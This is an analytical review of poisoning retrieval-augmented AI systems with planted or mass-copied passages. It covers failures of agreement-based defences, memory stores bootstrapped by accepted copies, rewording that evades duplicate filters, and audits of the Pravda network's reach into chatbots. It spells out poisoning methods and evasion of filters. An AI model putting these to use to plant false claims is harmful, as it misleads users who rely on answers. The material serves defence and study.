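|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1987 twice, 1989 once | 1987 | The two for 1987 | 10 of 10 |
| One | 1987 twice, 1989 once, 1992 once | 1987 | The two for 1987 | 6 of 10 |
| Two | 1987 twice, 1989 once, 1992 twice | Tie | Tie, broken by rank | 3 of 10 |
| Three | 1987 twice, 1992 three times | 1992 | The three for 1992 | 1 of 10 |

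With one planted passage, both the vote and the graph give the right year. The vote still doesn't qualify for RobustRAG's certificate, which requires a lead of more than one, because 1987 leads 1989 by only one among the passages that weren't planted. The certificate has to cover any passage the attacker could have planted, and one giving 1989 would have forced a tie.

Two planted passages tie with the two honest passages that give 1987. ReliabilityRAG breaks the tie by rank, so in this example it selects the planted pair. If only one honest passage had given 1987, the planted pair would have won without a tie-break, with two votes against one for 1987 and one for 1989. That case is closer to the benchmark, because most queries on the original Natural Questions corpus retrieve only one correct passage.

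The last column applies PRA-RAG's condition to pairs of passages. More than half of the ten pairs must be clean, so the certificate holds with one planted passage and fails with two.

With three planted passages, no rule that only counts agreeing passages can recover the correct year. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, noting that even a person couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone if malicious ones outnumbered useful ones.

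### Measured failure by number of planted passages

Li, Guo and Xu tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG on the Natural Questions retrievals described in the previous section, in which up to three of the top five passages were planted. Their primary reader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which gave short answers. The table compares attack success rates for the two defences and an unprotected reader.

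| Planted passages retrieved | RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG | No defence |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.8% | 48.4% |
| Two | 51.9% | 54.3% |
| Three | 59.1% | 57.8% |

The defences roughly halved the success of a lone planted passage and made almost no difference against two or three. The two columns come from different tests, so small gaps between them mean little. The figures for the unprotected reader come from the controlled test described in the previous section. The figures for the defences come from grouping questions by how many planted passages the retriever happened to return, and the questions for which it returned three may be harder for other reasons.

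Two planted passages out of five can be enough to pass an agreement check. If the three honest passages give different answers, or none, the planted pair is the largest group that agrees. The danger therefore depends on how many honest passages give the same answer, not on whether the planted passages are a majority.

The two defences have identical figures because they work the same way on short answers. In this experiment, two answers either matched or contradicted each other, so a set of passages without contradictions all gave the same answer. Choosing the largest such set therefore meant choosing the most common answer. Li, Guo and Xu implemented RobustRAG as a vote for the most common answer, and the two methods gave the same prediction on every question.

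The experiment therefore tested the voting rule that the methods share, without RobustRAG's keyword step or ReliabilityRAG's NLI model. The full versions could give different results, particularly on long answers, where two passages can differ without contradicting each other. But planted passages that support the same claim would still be consistent with one another, so a larger group of them would still have the advantage in ReliabilityRAG's graph.

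Across all the exposed questions, the defences reduced attack success modestly, from 57.6% to 51.2%. They also reduced clean accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%, so the system lost about a third of its correct answers when it was not under attack. Xiang and colleagues found a much smaller drop in accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama 2, from 57% without RobustRAG to 53–56% with it. They retrieved ten passages by web search, which probably supplied more passages that answered the question. When only one passage has the answer, guesses based on the others can outvote it.

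The results were somewhat better when the planted passages had to get through the keyword search first. Attack success was then 41.7% with the defences and 51.3% without, as expected when fewer planted passages arrive together. On HotpotQA, however, attack success was 75.1% with RobustRAG, slightly above the 73.5% for the unprotected reader. Results on Natural Questions were similar with a newer reader, Qwen3.5-9B, at 47.7% with defence and 52.8% without.

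None of this refutes the certificates, as Li, Guo and Xu point out. The proofs apply when enough useful, honest passages agree with each other, and many of the tested questions did not meet that condition. In practice, however, an attacker who can choose the question can look for one that doesn't meet it.

### When accepted copies support later copies

Unlike an answer-time check, which starts over with each question, a storage-time check also uses entries it has already accepted, so one mistake can affect later decisions.

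A system might accept a knowledge entry once two other entries support it. Until then, the entry waits in a queue, where it still counts as support for other entries. If an attacker submits three copies of a false claim one at a time, the first two wait because they have fewer than two supporters. The third has two supporters, so the system accepts it, and then accepts the first two because they now have two supporters each. If the rule required t supporters, the attacker would need t + 1 copies. Raising t by one therefore forces the attacker to submit only one more copy, but it also keeps out true claims that few documents mention.

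Counting support only from entries the system has already accepted would keep out the three copies, but also every true claim on a new subject, since nothing in the store could support it. A usable system therefore needs another way to admit entries, such as approval by a person or an exemption for certain channels. If two copies of the false claim get in that way, even through an honest mistake, every later copy satisfies the rule. Each accepted copy would then add to the apparent support for the next.

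The stored copies also obstruct corrections. If an honest entry contradicts them, no stored entry agrees with it, so the system holds it until two more honest entries arrive. Some systems also check new entries for consistency with what they already store, and these might reject the correction outright. The attacker has to get the copies past the storage check only once, whereas at answer time the planted passages have to outrank and outnumber the honest ones every time someone asks.

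Deleting one bad entry may not help. If the store holds four copies and an operator removes one, each of the remaining three still agrees with two others, so all three would pass even if the system rechecked every entry. The operator would have to identify the copies as a group, remove at least two of them, and then apply the rule again to the rest.

Planted evidence can also push up the running count in Huang and Ma's system, which adds supporting evidence and subtracts opposing evidence. Suppose the threshold is three, and each batch contains one honest piece of evidence against a false claim and two planted pieces for it. The count rises by one per batch and reaches the threshold after three batches. The attacker needs only a small lead in each batch because the leads add up. Huang and Ma did not study attacks, so their results can't show how often this one would work.

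An assistant can also produce the copies itself, so an attacker may need to plant only one passage. Suppose the assistant retrieves that passage, gives the false answer and saves that answer as a note. Later, a user asks the same question in different words, and the assistant retrieves the passage again and saves a second note. The memory now contains two agreeing entries from one document, which are enough under the rule above to admit a third.

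A system can prevent this kind of duplication by recording which documents each note came from and counting those documents instead of the notes, so the two notes would count once. The same record would not help with three planted pages at three web addresses, because it would correctly list three different documents without identifying who wrote them.

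## Are reworded copies harder to catch and more persuasive than exact ones?

A system could remove duplicates before counting how many passages agree. Three pasted copies of one page would count once, even if they came from three web addresses. But the system has to recognise the copies first, and an attacker with a language model can reword a passage with almost no effort.

### How software finds near-duplicates

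Exact hashing is the simplest way to detect duplicates. The software converts each text into a short code, called a hash, and flags texts with the same hash. It is fast and almost never matches two different texts, but changing one word changes the hash.

Jaccard similarity tolerates small edits. It treats each text as a set of words and divides the number of words the two sets share by the number of different words in both sets together:

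J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sentences "The museum opened in 1987" and "Its doors first admitted visitors in 1987" share two words ("in" and "1987") out of ten distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.2. "The museum opened in 1992" shares four out of six distinct words with the first sentence, so J is 0.67. The contradiction scores much higher than the paraphrase because Jaccard similarity measures shared wording, regardless of what the texts claim.

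People who clean training text for language models usually compare short overlapping runs of text instead of single words. The pipeline in *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) uses runs of three words and removes near-duplicates with a similarity of at least 0.80. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a similar threshold with runs of five characters, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) a threshold of 0.95 with runs of seven. Longer runs make rewording even harder to detect. The two sentences about 1987 share no three-word run, so their similarity drops from 0.2 to 0.

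Comparing every pair of documents takes too long in a large collection, since a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. MinHash, which *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) credits to a 1997 paper by Broder, estimates the Jaccard similarity from a short summary of each document. A hash function assigns a number to every word or run in a document, and the software keeps only the smallest. Every distinct word or run across two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the probability that both documents have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity. The software repeats this with many hash functions and uses the share of matching minimums as its estimate. With the 64 functions in the *SomaliWeb* pipeline, the standard error is at most about 0.06.

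That pipeline also avoids most comparisons by splitting the 64 numbers into 16 bands of four and comparing only documents that match on a whole band. Two documents with similarity s pass this test with probability 1 − (1 − s⁴)¹⁶, which is over 99.9% when s is 0.8 and about 2.5% when s is 0.2. The software therefore rarely compares a pair of heavily reworded copies. MinHash approximates Jaccard similarity and shares its weaknesses. The Beam report warns that paraphrases and translations can have low Jaccard similarity, and describes deduplication as a practical but imperfect control.

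Embeddings can catch reworded copies because they place texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. However, two honest passages written independently about the same museum also have similar embeddings. A high score is therefore evidence of a shared subject, and only indirectly of a shared origin.

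### Filtering reworded copies

*A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) measured how well these filters catch reworded copies. (A sybil is one of several false identities controlled by the same party.) For each question, a language model wrote six passages of about 100 words supporting the same false answer. The published benchmark has 2,982 of these groups, for questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On average, two passages in a group shared 32% of their combined distinct tokens (a Jaccard similarity of 0.32).

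For 500 questions, Lee and Kim also made groups of six near-identical passages, with an average overlap of about 1.00. They then compared how often each filter caught the two kinds of group.

| Filter and threshold | Near-identical groups caught | Reworded groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap, 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity, 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
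| Embedding similarity, 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity, 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The first row shows 0% because Lee and Kim filtered the reworded groups for overlap when they built the benchmark, and no pair in the published set exceeds 0.60. The result shows that a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) can write six passages that stay below the threshold, and well below thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95. A lower threshold might catch them, but without a false-alarm rate for token overlap, we can't tell how many legitimate passages it would also flag.

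At a threshold of 0.95, the embedding filter caught about six reworded groups in seven and flagged fewer than one honest pair in fifty. But that false-alarm rate applies to each pair, and ten retrieved passages form 45 pairs. If all ten were honest and about the same topic, the filter would flag an average of 0.8 pairs per question at 0.95, and more than five at 0.90. A system that deleted one passage from every flagged pair would lose some of the honest agreement that protects it. The filter may also catch fewer reworded groups in practice, because Lee and Kim's passages only had to avoid sharing words, and an attacker who expected an embedding filter could write passages to evade it too.

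Lee and Kim also tried a perplexity filter, which scores how predictable a passage is to a language model. It flagged 95.7% of the near-identical groups and 99.0% of the reworded ones. They give no false-alarm rate for this filter either. It flagged passages for being easy to predict, and a lot of ordinary prose is easy to predict too.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, found a similar difference between filters that compare words and filters that compare meanings. They rewrote marketing briefs for fictional products, each in four genres. Exact hashing and MinHash failed to group any of the rewrites, while an embedding filter distinguished them from sets of four records with separate origins. They call this only a sanity check, because they generated the texts from deliberately structured templates.

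They also prove a limit that applies to any method based on text alone. If the same texts could have come from one origin or several, no fixed rule can always tell which. A better embedding model can improve the odds of a correct guess but can't remove this limit.

Rewording helps an attacker fool a check that counts answers because reworded copies can get past a duplicate filter. Without that filter, the attacker would gain little by rewording. RobustRAG, for example, gets one answer from each passage, so an exact copy adds as much to the count as a reworded one. When a language model reads all the passages together, however, the wording can also affect its answer.

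### What the reader does with each kind of copy

An attack success rate counts only outputs that give the attacker's answer, so it misses other kinds of damage. Lee and Kim sorted the reader's outputs into four outcomes: the correct answer ("gold"), the attacker's answer ("hijack"), a refusal to answer ("abstention") and some third answer ("drift").

The experiment compared the two kinds of copy on the same 500 questions. The reader, an open model called Qwen2.5-72B, saw a fixed set of ten passages for each question. Six were planted, two supported the correct answer, and two were filler.

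| Outcome | Six near-identical copies | Six reworded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Attacker's answer | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Refusal to answer | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Some third answer | 41.4% | 27.2% |

Rewording raised the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 22.4). But the reader was correct less than 20% of the time with either kind of copy, and slightly less often with the near-identical ones. The near-identical copies would seem almost harmless if judged only by attack success rate.

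The type of failure also matters when a system stores its answers. A refusal adds nothing to the knowledge base, but an answer that is neither correct nor the one the attacker wanted can become a false entry.

Lee and Kim then gave the full set of reworded groups to five models: Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. With the same fixed mix of passages, the models gave the attacker's answer 16 to 22% of the time and the correct one 12 to 19% of the time. The attack succeeded about 21% of the time on both Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, but Qwen refused more often (36.0% of questions, against 19.5%) and gave a third answer less often (23.8%, against 41.0%). Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because GPT-OSS ran out of space on 14 to 23% of the questions and the evaluator counted its unfinished outputs as third answers.

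In another test, the planted passages had to compete for places in the top ten. Lee and Kim stress that refusals and third answers then made up 47 to 66% of all outputs, which an attack success rate would not count. With nothing planted, these outcomes made up 52 to 71% of outputs, and their combined share fell under attack for every reader, so the attack did not cause most of them.

Lee and Kim gave Qwen2.5-72B the fixed mix of passages for questions it had answered correctly with nothing planted, which separates the damage from these ordinary failures. It still answered about 30% of them correctly. It gave the attacker's answer on 26%, refused on 31% and gave a different wrong answer on 12%.

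### Does variety look like independence?

Two people who write separately about an event rarely choose the same sentences, so identical wording suggests copying, and varied wording suggests, less strongly, separate authors. A language model trained on human writing may have learned this pattern, which would explain why it gave the attacker's answer more often when the copies were reworded. Varied wording is misleading when one party writes every version and changes the wording on purpose.

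Lee and Kim's experiment can't confirm this explanation, because rewording changes more than the apparent number of authors. Six reworded passages can contain different supporting details, and one may make the case better than the others. Six near-identical passages are also a strange input, so a reader might refuse for reasons unrelated to independence. A better test would add a third set of passages from separate authors, matched for detail and quality.

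The comparison also used a single reader, and that reader had helped to vet the reworded groups. The planted passages always outnumbered the correct ones by three to one. A different ratio could narrow or widen the gap between the two kinds of copy.

Some groups also did not fully support the false answer. The vetting step rejected a group only if at least three of its six passages supported the correct answer and not the false one. When Lee and Kim checked 100 published groups by hand, 76 met their strict standard for supporting the false answer, and in 92 most of the passages supported it. The five readers gave the attacker's answer 3.6 points more often on average on the 76 strict groups than on the full set, so the weaker groups probably make the attack look less effective than it is.

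The 41.4% rate of third answers for near-identical copies is surprising, since all six copies should support the same false answer. Mislabelling may partly explain it. Lee and Kim changed the recorded false answer in about a third of an earlier pool of groups because the passages mainly supported a different one. If similar errors remained in the near-identical groups, the evaluator would have counted some successful attacks as third answers. The manual checks they describe cover the reworded groups, so they don't show whether the near-identical groups were mislabelled.

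### Other experiments on repetition

Several other experiments found that exact copies can be very persuasive. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting tables of facts about a fictional person, place or organisation. The models generally preferred a table from a government source to one from a social media user. When the researchers showed the social media table twice, all 13 preferred its version. The repetition shifted the models' preference by 30 points on average, almost as much as the 34 points when the second copy came from a different user. Naming both users above a single copy shifted it by only 6 points, so repeating the text had a much larger effect than adding a source.

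Schuster and colleagues also told the models that repetition alone should not influence their choice. This reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original preference. Fine-tuning one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and adding a prompt about credibility together removed almost four-fifths of the effect.

Liu and colleagues found large effects with passages from real documents. They started with two passages supporting one answer to a yes/no question and one supporting the other, then showed the single passage four times. Across six models, this moved choices towards the repeated passage's answer by 9 to 52 points.

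In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) found that rewording made little difference in six small open models. After a model answered a question correctly, they inserted six lines asserting the same wrong answer, with no speaker named, and asked again. The model changed to a wrong answer 66.5% of the time when the lines were identical and 65.9% when they were paraphrased. When it was only asked to check its answer, it gave a wrong one 10.3% of the time.

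The format of these tests may explain some of the disagreement with Lee and Kim. Schuster and colleagues' repetition test and Liu and colleagues' main tests forced a choice between two answers, so a model that would otherwise have refused had to choose one. Lee and Kim's reader could refuse or give a third answer, and with near-identical copies it usually did one or the other. But format can't explain all of the disagreement, because repeated assertions still overturned 75.4% of correct answers when Hu and Qu hid the answer options from two of their models.

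In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) asked models controversial yes/no questions, then gave each model up to ten documents that opposed its initial answer. These were either separate web documents or paraphrases of a single one.

| Model | Answer changed with separate documents | Answer changed with paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
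| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers than separate documents did in every model, but each change took more documents. Among the answers that changed, the average was 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 separate documents. Paraphrases had less influence when the model first received one document from each side. In that setting, Llama 3.1 70B responded more to separate documents, although some of the smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. Honest passages that contradict the planted ones may therefore help both by adding to the number of opposing documents and by weakening the effect of repetition.

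Repetition doesn't always help. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked small open models about invented events, using only documents that supported the correct answer. Neither exact copies nor paraphrases made the models significantly more accurate, while documents from different genres improved accuracy by 17 to 47%. With no false claims to outnumber, a second copy could help only if the model had missed the answer in the first. A news story and a blog post present the same fact in different ways, which gives the model another chance to find it.

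Liu and colleagues tested something closer to a planted campaign, using the marketing briefs rewritten in four genres. They presented the same text, in the same order, as either one record or four. Splitting it into four raised its influence by 10 to 27 points in three models and lowered it by 4 in the other, Mistral 7B. They also tried merging four records with separate origins into one. A model that tracked independence should have given the merged text less weight, but Qwen3-8B gave it slightly more on average. The order of the records mattered far more in that model, where merging lowered their influence by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the reverse.

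Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025, and many have fewer than ten billion parameters. None of the experiments with repeated documents used a leading model from 2026. The nearest evidence is from *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3. When a user simply kept repeating an answer, the models adopted it 15.0% of the time. This is far below Hu and Qu's 66.5%, but the tasks differed and the repetition came from a user, so we can't attribute the gap to better models.

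The number of repetitions may matter less than whether the claim appears at all. In the same study, 84.0% of the answers models had adopted by the end first appeared after the user's first push. In Li, Guo and Xu's results with retrieved passages, the first planted passage also accounted for most of the rise in attack success on an unprotected reader. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026), which includes cases with 1,000 repetitions, reports that the effect of repetition can level off, arrive late or never appear, depending on the question.

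## Has mass copying misled AI systems outside the laboratory?

To show that mass copying misled an AI system on the open web, an investigator would have to establish that copies of a false claim exist, that the system retrieved them, and that their number changed its answer. Researchers have established the first point thoroughly, and the second for some chatbots and some questions. The audits and incidents below do not establish the third. Researchers can test it in a laboratory by planting three copies instead of one and measuring the difference, but nobody controls how many copies a search of the open web returns.

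### Copying that nobody planned

False claims spread by copying before chatbots existed. In 2008, an incorrect report that United Airlines had filed for a second bankruptcy made the company's shares fall sharply before a correction appeared. Berti-Equille and colleagues used this case to motivate their research on copying between sources, as well as an obituary of Steve Jobs that was sent to thousands of corporate clients that August, three years before he died. The United case shows how quickly a false report can do damage, but the researchers don't trace who copied it or measure whether repetition made investors more likely to believe it.

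The spread of an invented name for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, is easier to trace. Walsh (2014), in *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark*, retells the story from an article by Eric Randall. In July 2008, a 17-year-old student named Dylan Breves added to Wikipedia's article on the coati that it was also known as a Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. About a year later, a web search for the name returned hundreds of sites about coatis, and newspapers including the Independent and the Daily Mail went on to use it. Wikipedia's article eventually cited a newspaper story that had repeated the name, so the claim seemed to have independent support, although it had come from Wikipedia.

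After Randall exposed the joke in 2014, an editor on the article's Wikipedia discussion page asked others not to restore the name without a source from before 2008. This was a sensible test, because nothing published before the edit could have copied it. Another editor objected that people online now did call coatis Brazilian aardvarks, so the article should include the name and explain where it came from. A year before Randall exposed the joke, an agreement check would have found the name in an encyclopedia, several newspapers and hundreds of websites, even though all of them traced back to the same edit.

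### The Pravda network

The main candidate for deliberate mass copying is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced its administration to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. *The Pravda network*, by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, reports an output of more than 3.7 million articles repurposed from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels. ISD's *Link by link hundreds of webpages cite pro-Russia Pravda network* identifies pro-Russian Telegram channels as the main source. One operator has therefore put the same claims at many web addresses.

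Few people read these sites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 150 of them, and cites an estimate of 955 visitors a month for one of the English-language sites. NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, infer that the network is aimed at AI systems, which might be trained on its articles or find them through a search engine. The nonprofit calls this tactic "LLM grooming".

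A small readership is weak evidence of that purpose, because Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, as *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out. Leaked documents from a different Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, are more direct evidence that somebody has this aim. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a proposal to publish web pages in bulk for Germany, partly to "train" AI platforms, though the proposal doesn't show that the method works.

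### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to the full text, which the AI Incident Database (2025) reproduces, NewsGuard tested each chatbot on 15 false claims spread by the network, using three styles of prompt for each claim. "Innocent" prompts asked about the claim neutrally, "leading" prompts assumed it was true, and "malign" prompts tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for bypassing its safeguards.

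Alyukov and colleagues ran their audit on 22 April 2025, about six weeks after NewsGuard published. They put 13 yes/no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, and asked for an explanation and a list of sources. Five questions came from NewsGuard's claims, three concerned well-known claims that the press had widely debunked, and five concerned obscure details found only in the network's stories. The researchers repeated each question four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern.

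| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 33.6% | 5% |
| Answers that cited the network | 12.4% | 8% |
| Prompts that assumed the claim or sought misinformation | Two-thirds | None |

The two audits' rates of false answers differ more than sixfold, but their citation rates are fairly close, so the difference lies mostly in how the chatbots used the network's pages when they found them. That depended a lot on the prompt. One NewsGuard prompt asked why Ukraine's President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, which he had not done. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. When Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, none of the 32 answers cited the network.

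Without a breakdown by prompt style, NewsGuard's 33% can't be used to estimate how often chatbots repeat a false claim when someone asks in good faith. Each of the three styles accounts for 150 answers, and the chatbots repeated a false claim in 151. From these totals alone, nearly all 151 could have been responses to malign prompts, although NewsGuard's examples rule out that extreme.

The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard put outright rebuttals, 48% of the answers, in a separate category, so Alyukov and colleagues go too far when they accuse it of lumping repeated claims together with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. Their criticism does apply to the answers with caveats.

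Differences in wording and scoring don't fully explain the gap between the two audits. Both used the same wording to ask whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated this false claim as fact and cited the network. In the later audit, 6 of 32 answers cited the network, all from Grok-2. The choice of chatbots may account for the gap. The delay between the audits may also have mattered, since by April a search could have found NewsGuard's report debunking the claim.

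### Do gaps in coverage rule out manipulation?

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if the network had broadly influenced chatbots, its sites should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. The sites appeared in none of the 96 answers about well-known claims, 14 of the 160 based on NewsGuard's claims and 20 of the 160 about obscure details. Only four of these 34 answers used the network's pages to support a false claim. The researchers conclude that the citations result from data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, rather than from successful manipulation.

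All 34 citations came from five combinations of a chatbot and a question, and in three of those Copilot cited the network in all eight answers. Repeating a question to the same chatbot rarely changed the result, so the 34 citations are closer to five independent observations. The researchers call the audit preliminary and warn against generalising from it.

Data voids and manipulation are also compatible explanations. Since planted passages are most effective where honest coverage is thin, a network that copied everything it could find would appear mainly in answers to obscure questions, even if its operators had never thought about data voids. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a campaign trying to exploit such gaps would concentrate on niche topics, whereas this one translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish. That is a fair argument about the operators' strategy, but it doesn't show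 that their copying had no effect.

Data voids weaken the case that agreement among copies misleads chatbots. If nobody else has written about a claim, one page may be enough to mislead them. Publishing millions of articles would then help by covering more obscure questions, even if the number of agreeing pages had no effect on chatbots' answers. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), a later work by NewsGuard's lead author, describes how propaganda exploits these gaps. The two sides therefore agree about where chatbots are vulnerable, and disagree mainly about how much the network is to blame.

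### Audits and incidents from 2026

The choice of questions again explains much of the variation in the 2026 results. Policy Genome, a Ukrainian initiative, asked about widely covered Russian narratives, including those about the Bucha massacre and the downing of flight MH17. According to 24 Kanal's *Заставляют врать о войне*, the Western models Policy Genome tested were mostly accurate.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, which monitors disinformation, deliberately used questions with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and repeated the claim in 70% and 71% of them. These rates include answers that named a Russian source and warned the reader about it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34%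 of each model's 128 answers. These last two figures are more comparable to the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, though GDI's questions were much harder.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude's answer attributed the claim to Russia's Defence Ministry and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry. Claude could identify this shared origin because the news outlets named their source. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

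The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from articles by a single Russian front organisation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Al Jazeera's *باحثون للجزيرة نت*, which includes interviews with the researchers, reports that many answers rejected the claims but others repeated them without a warning or lent them credibility. The models included small ones such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2, according to Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*, so the results may not apply to the strongest chatbots. The audit shows that chatbots can pick up false claims from a single publisher, but it does not show whether more copies would make them do so more often.

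A case from Reddit looks more like a coordinated attempt to fake agreement. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a group devoted to feeding false information to AI systems once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Trump had died of rabies. If the account is right, posts on a public forum changed an answer. The account doesn't show how many posts the system retrieved or whether one would have been enough.

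### Did the number of copies change any answer?

DW, the German broadcaster, reports that analysts are convinced the volume of Pravda articles affects what chatbots produce, but the audits don't test this. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit repeated the Truth Social claim and cited three of the network's articles, which is good evidence that it retrieved several copies. But it might have given the same answer after finding only one, since a single planted passage was often enough in the laboratory.

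GDI came closest to a causal test. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches and compared 34 matched pairs of answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Yet Claude agreed with the claims about as often, in 10 answers under one condition and 13 under the other. With so few answers, the test could easily have missed a real effect of ten or twenty percentage points.

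If the lack of change is real, the claims may have reached Claude through sites that weren't on the list. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders examined 2,183 search results in nine languages for Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda sites missed most of the documents that supported such a narrative, because mainstream sites also carried these narratives. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cited the network. These citations give the network's claims a route into chatbots through a more trusted site, much like the newspaper stories about the Brazilian aardvark. Counting links to the network's own domains therefore underestimates how often its claims, or claims it copied, reach a chatbot.

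NewsGuard reports better results with a different remedy. In its *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, an executive says that adding two of the company's datasets to commercial models as guardrails "completely eliminated" false claims in answers to its test questions. NewsGuard sells its data, so an independent test would be more convincing. A guardrail that recognises a false claim can block it however many pages repeat it.

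Some developers have acted without waiting for better evidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the network's domains from its training data, citing NewsGuard's one-third figure among their reasons. Excluding known propaganda sites is reasonable even if that figure overstates the danger, but it doesn't help measure the effect of copying.

A chatbot company could measure the effect of the number of copies by taking questions for which its search returns several of the network's pages, removing all but one, and comparing the answers. Replacing the removed pages with irrelevant ones would keep the amount of text the same. GDI's test removed all the listed sites together, so even a large change in the answers would have shown that the sites mattered, but not whether the number of copies did.

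## How does truth-discovery research detect that one source copied another?

Counting each origin once requires knowing which sources copied, and copiers rarely disclose it. Database researchers took up this problem in the late 2000s for websites that publish facts in tables, such as booksellers' catalogues and restaurant listings. Their truth-discovery methods infer copying from the published values alone.

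### Shared mistakes as evidence

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes a set of sources that give values for many objects. An object is one fact about one thing, such as the director of a film, and would fill one cell of a database table. Each object has one true value and n possible false ones.

A copier in this model copies each of its values with probability c and supplies the rest itself. If it checks a copied value and changes it, the new value counts as its own.

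Truth-discovery methods look for shared mistakes, which are much better evidence of copying than agreement alone. Two careful encyclopedias agree on most facts simply because both are right. Berti-Equille and colleagues compare the method to how a teacher checks a multiple-choice quiz for cheating. Pupils with the same right answers may both have studied, so the teacher looks for shared wrong answers, which probably mean the pupils sat together.

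Suppose two independent sources are each right 80% of the time, and each object has 100 equally likely false values. The sources give the same true value for 64% of objects. Both are wrong for 4% of objects, and they pick the same false value in a hundredth of those cases, or one object in 2,500. If one source instead copies 80% of its values from the other, they share a false value for about 16% of objects, 400 times as often, and a true value for 77%, only 1.2 times as often.

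### The probability of copying

The table gives the general formulas in a later version, from *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015). A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies of the two sources, meaning the share of each source's values that are true.

| What the two sources do | Probability if they are independent | Probability if the second copies from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same true value | A₁A₂ | cA₁ + (1−c)A₁A₂ |
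| Give the same false value | (1−A₁)(1−A₂)/n | c(1−A₁) + (1−c)(1−A₁)(1−A₂)/n |
| Give different values | D, whatever remains | (1−c)D |

The right-hand column combines two cases. With probability c, the second source copied the value, so the two sources agree and are right as often as the first source is. With probability 1−c, it didn't copy this value, and the probabilities are the same as for independent sources.

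Dividing the right-hand column by the middle one shows how much each observation changes the odds of copying:

- a shared true value multiplies them by 1 − c + c/A₂
- a shared false value multiplies them by 1 − c + cn/(1−A₂)
- a difference multiplies them by 1 − c

The accuracy of the original source cancels out, so only the suspected copier's accuracy matters. In the example with 80% accuracy, c = 0.8 and n = 100, the three multipliers are 1.2, about 400 and 0.2, so one shared mistake outweighs three disagreements.

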